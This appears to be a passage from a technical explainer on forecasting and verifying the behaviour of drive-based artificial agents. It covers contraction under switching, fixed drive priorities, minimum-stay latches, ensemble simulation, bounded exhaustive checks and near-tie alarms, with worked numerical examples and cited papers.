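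Cai and colleagues then analysed how these emotions changed over time, using Lewis's theory of emotion as a dynamic process. They found "hints of phase transitions", with three phases: a trigger, self-amplification and self-stabilisation. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues also used a model of this kind to control a virtual robot in a game.

The phases matter for contraction because amplification and stabilisation could have opposite effects on a forecast. Suppose a gap between two runs doubles at each of three steps while an emotion builds up, then shrinks by 30 per cent a step for ten steps. It ends at 23 per cent of its original size, so the episode is contracting overall, but at its peak the gap is eight times its original size. If the agent has to act at that moment, it may choose differently in the two runs, and they may never converge again. An average over the episode would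 not show this. The three phases also describe an order of events, and to forecast the next episode an inspector needs to know what level of each variable triggers it.

### Strict priorities and minimum stays

A designer can avoid ties between drives by ranking them in a fixed order, so that thirst, for example, always comes before hunger once thirst reaches 30. This mainly improves predictions of the next action, because the inspector can go down the list and stop at the first drive whose condition holds, without comparing urgencies. Measurement errors also do less harm. If the display shows 30 when thirst is really 29.9, the agent usually turns to water a step later than predicted, whereas a similar error at a tie can lead the inspector to predict the wrong destination.

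A strict order can leave low-ranking needs unmet. Suppose three needs require 60, 30 and 20 per cent of the agent's time, which adds up to 110 per cent. Under a strict order, the first two get all the time they require and the third gets only the remaining 10 per cent, so its deficit grows for as long as the agent lives. The inspector can predict exactly which need will fail, but that doesn't help the agent. A rule that compares deficits would spread the shortage across the three needs.

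Another option is a simple latch, which keeps each drive in control for a minimum time before the agent can switch. During that time, the inspector knows which drive that is. The latch can also help with longer-term prediction, because frequent switching can make differences grow even if they would shrink under each rule alone.

For example, suppose two runs of an agent can differ in hunger and thirst. Each step of eating halves both gaps, then adds twice the old thirst gap to the hunger gap. Each step of drinking also halves both gaps, but adds twice the old hunger gap to the thirst gap. If the agent only eats or only drinks, both gaps eventually shrink towards zero. But if the runs start with a thirst gap of 1 and no hunger gap, one step of eating followed by one of drinking raises the thirst gap to 4.25. Five steps of eating followed by five of drinking reduce it to 0.39.

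Baum, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Seminorms To Analyze Contraction of Switched Systems With Only Non-Contracting Modes*, give a general formula for how long such stays must be. If a switch can enlarge the distance between two runs by a factor *g*, and the distance shrinks at a rate *r* between switches, the average stay must be longer than ln(*g*)/*r*. With *g* = 2 and *r* = 0.1, it must be longer than 6.9 units of time. They also extend the theory to systems in which no single rule contracts in every direction, provided the rules compensate for one another.

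Their result assumes that both runs switch at the same given times. In a drive-based agent, the deficits determine when the agent switches, so two runs can switch at different times. *On contraction analysis for hybrid systems* (Burden, Libby and Coogan, 2018) allows for this. Its conditions require differences between runs to shrink both during the continuous motion and across each switch, including the effect of switching slightly early or late. If either the motion or the switches enlarge differences, upper and lower limits on the time between switches still give a bound on the gap. But the paper assumes that nearby starts lead to nearby outcomes, which isn't true when two drives that lead to different places are tied.

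A minimum stay makes the agent less responsive. A robot that has to eat for five more steps won't dodge a falling shelf unless the designer allows interruptions, and each exception is another condition the inspector has to forecast. The latching experiments showed that an overly rigid stay can also be fatal.

### Many simulations from one reading

The designer can also improve the forecast without changing the agent, for example by running many simulations from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the measurement. This helps most with predicting the order of service, because it gives the inspector a probability for each possible order and shows when the forecast is no longer reliable.

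In the chaotic three-drive agent, a reserve measured at 0.300 could be off by up to 0.001 in either direction. Simulations started from values drawn uniformly from that range all produce the same first seven choices. At the eighth, about 89 per cent choose drive 3 and 11 per cent choose drive 2. A single simulation from 0.300 would have predicted drive 3 without showing that drive 2 was possible. Running many simulations doesn't extend the forecast horizon much, because the errors still double, but it shows the inspector when the forecast becomes uncertain.

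A thousand simulations take a thousand times as much computing as one, which is trivial for an agent with three numbers to update but substantial for a chatbot that calls a language model at every turn. The inspector also has to simulate the surroundings, and if every simulated user is polite, the probabilities won't apply to a rude one. Even many runs give limited reassurance that the agent will never reach a forbidden state. If none of 1,000 independent runs reaches a thirst of 100, the chance per run could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event that happens once in 10,000 runs, the inspector needs about 30,000 runs.

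### Checking every case for a few steps

An exhaustive check covers every case possible in the model, but only for a limited number of steps. It is most useful for ruling out a forbidden state in the near future, and the inspector can repeat it as the agent moves. Whether an agent will ever reach a given state can be undecidable, and limiting the number of steps avoids that problem.

The horizon has to be long enough for the agent to reach what it needs. Suppose thirst is at 58 and rises by 2 per step. A check over 20 steps passes because thirst reaches only 98. But if the nearest water is 25 steps away, the agent can no longer reach it before thirst hits 100, and the check will not fail until the next step. The check should also test whether the agent can always reach water within the horizon.

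Longer horizons require more computation. If the surroundings can change in two ways at each step, 20 steps allow about a million histories and 30 steps about a billion. A good checker can merge histories that lead to the same state, but there may not be many of these. An agent that acts only after a successful check is also less responsive, because it may have to stand still while the checker works, or turn down a good opportunity that the checker can't prove safe in time.

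### Alarms for near-ties

An alarm can warn the inspector when the two highest urgencies are nearly equal. If each reading can be wrong by at most *e*, the order of two urgencies is certain when their readings differ by more than 2*e*. When urgencies are rounded to whole numbers, *e* is 0.5, so the order is certain for readings of 46 and 48 but not for 46 and 47. The alarm shows when a prediction of the next action is unreliable, but not which action comes next.

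For the three-drive agent with an error of up to 0.001, the next choice is uncertain about 0.2 per cent of the time. An alarm for the choice five switches later has to allow for an error 32 times as large, so it goes off about 6 per cent of the time. An alarm for the choice eight switches later goes off about half the time.

In an agent that keeps its deficits balanced, near-ties are normal. The dithering food-and-water agent keeps returning to a near-tie, so its alarm would sound at almost every visit, and a person watching would soon ignore it. A narrower margin produces fewer alarms but misses some uncertain choices. The designer can also make the agent itself respond to the alarm, by taking another reading or briefly staying with its current drive. Either response takes time, which the agent doesn't have if both needs are severe.

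The alarm also misses some reversals. A strong cue, such as a pool coming into view, can raise an urgency far above its rival in a single step, so there is no near-tie to detect beforehand.
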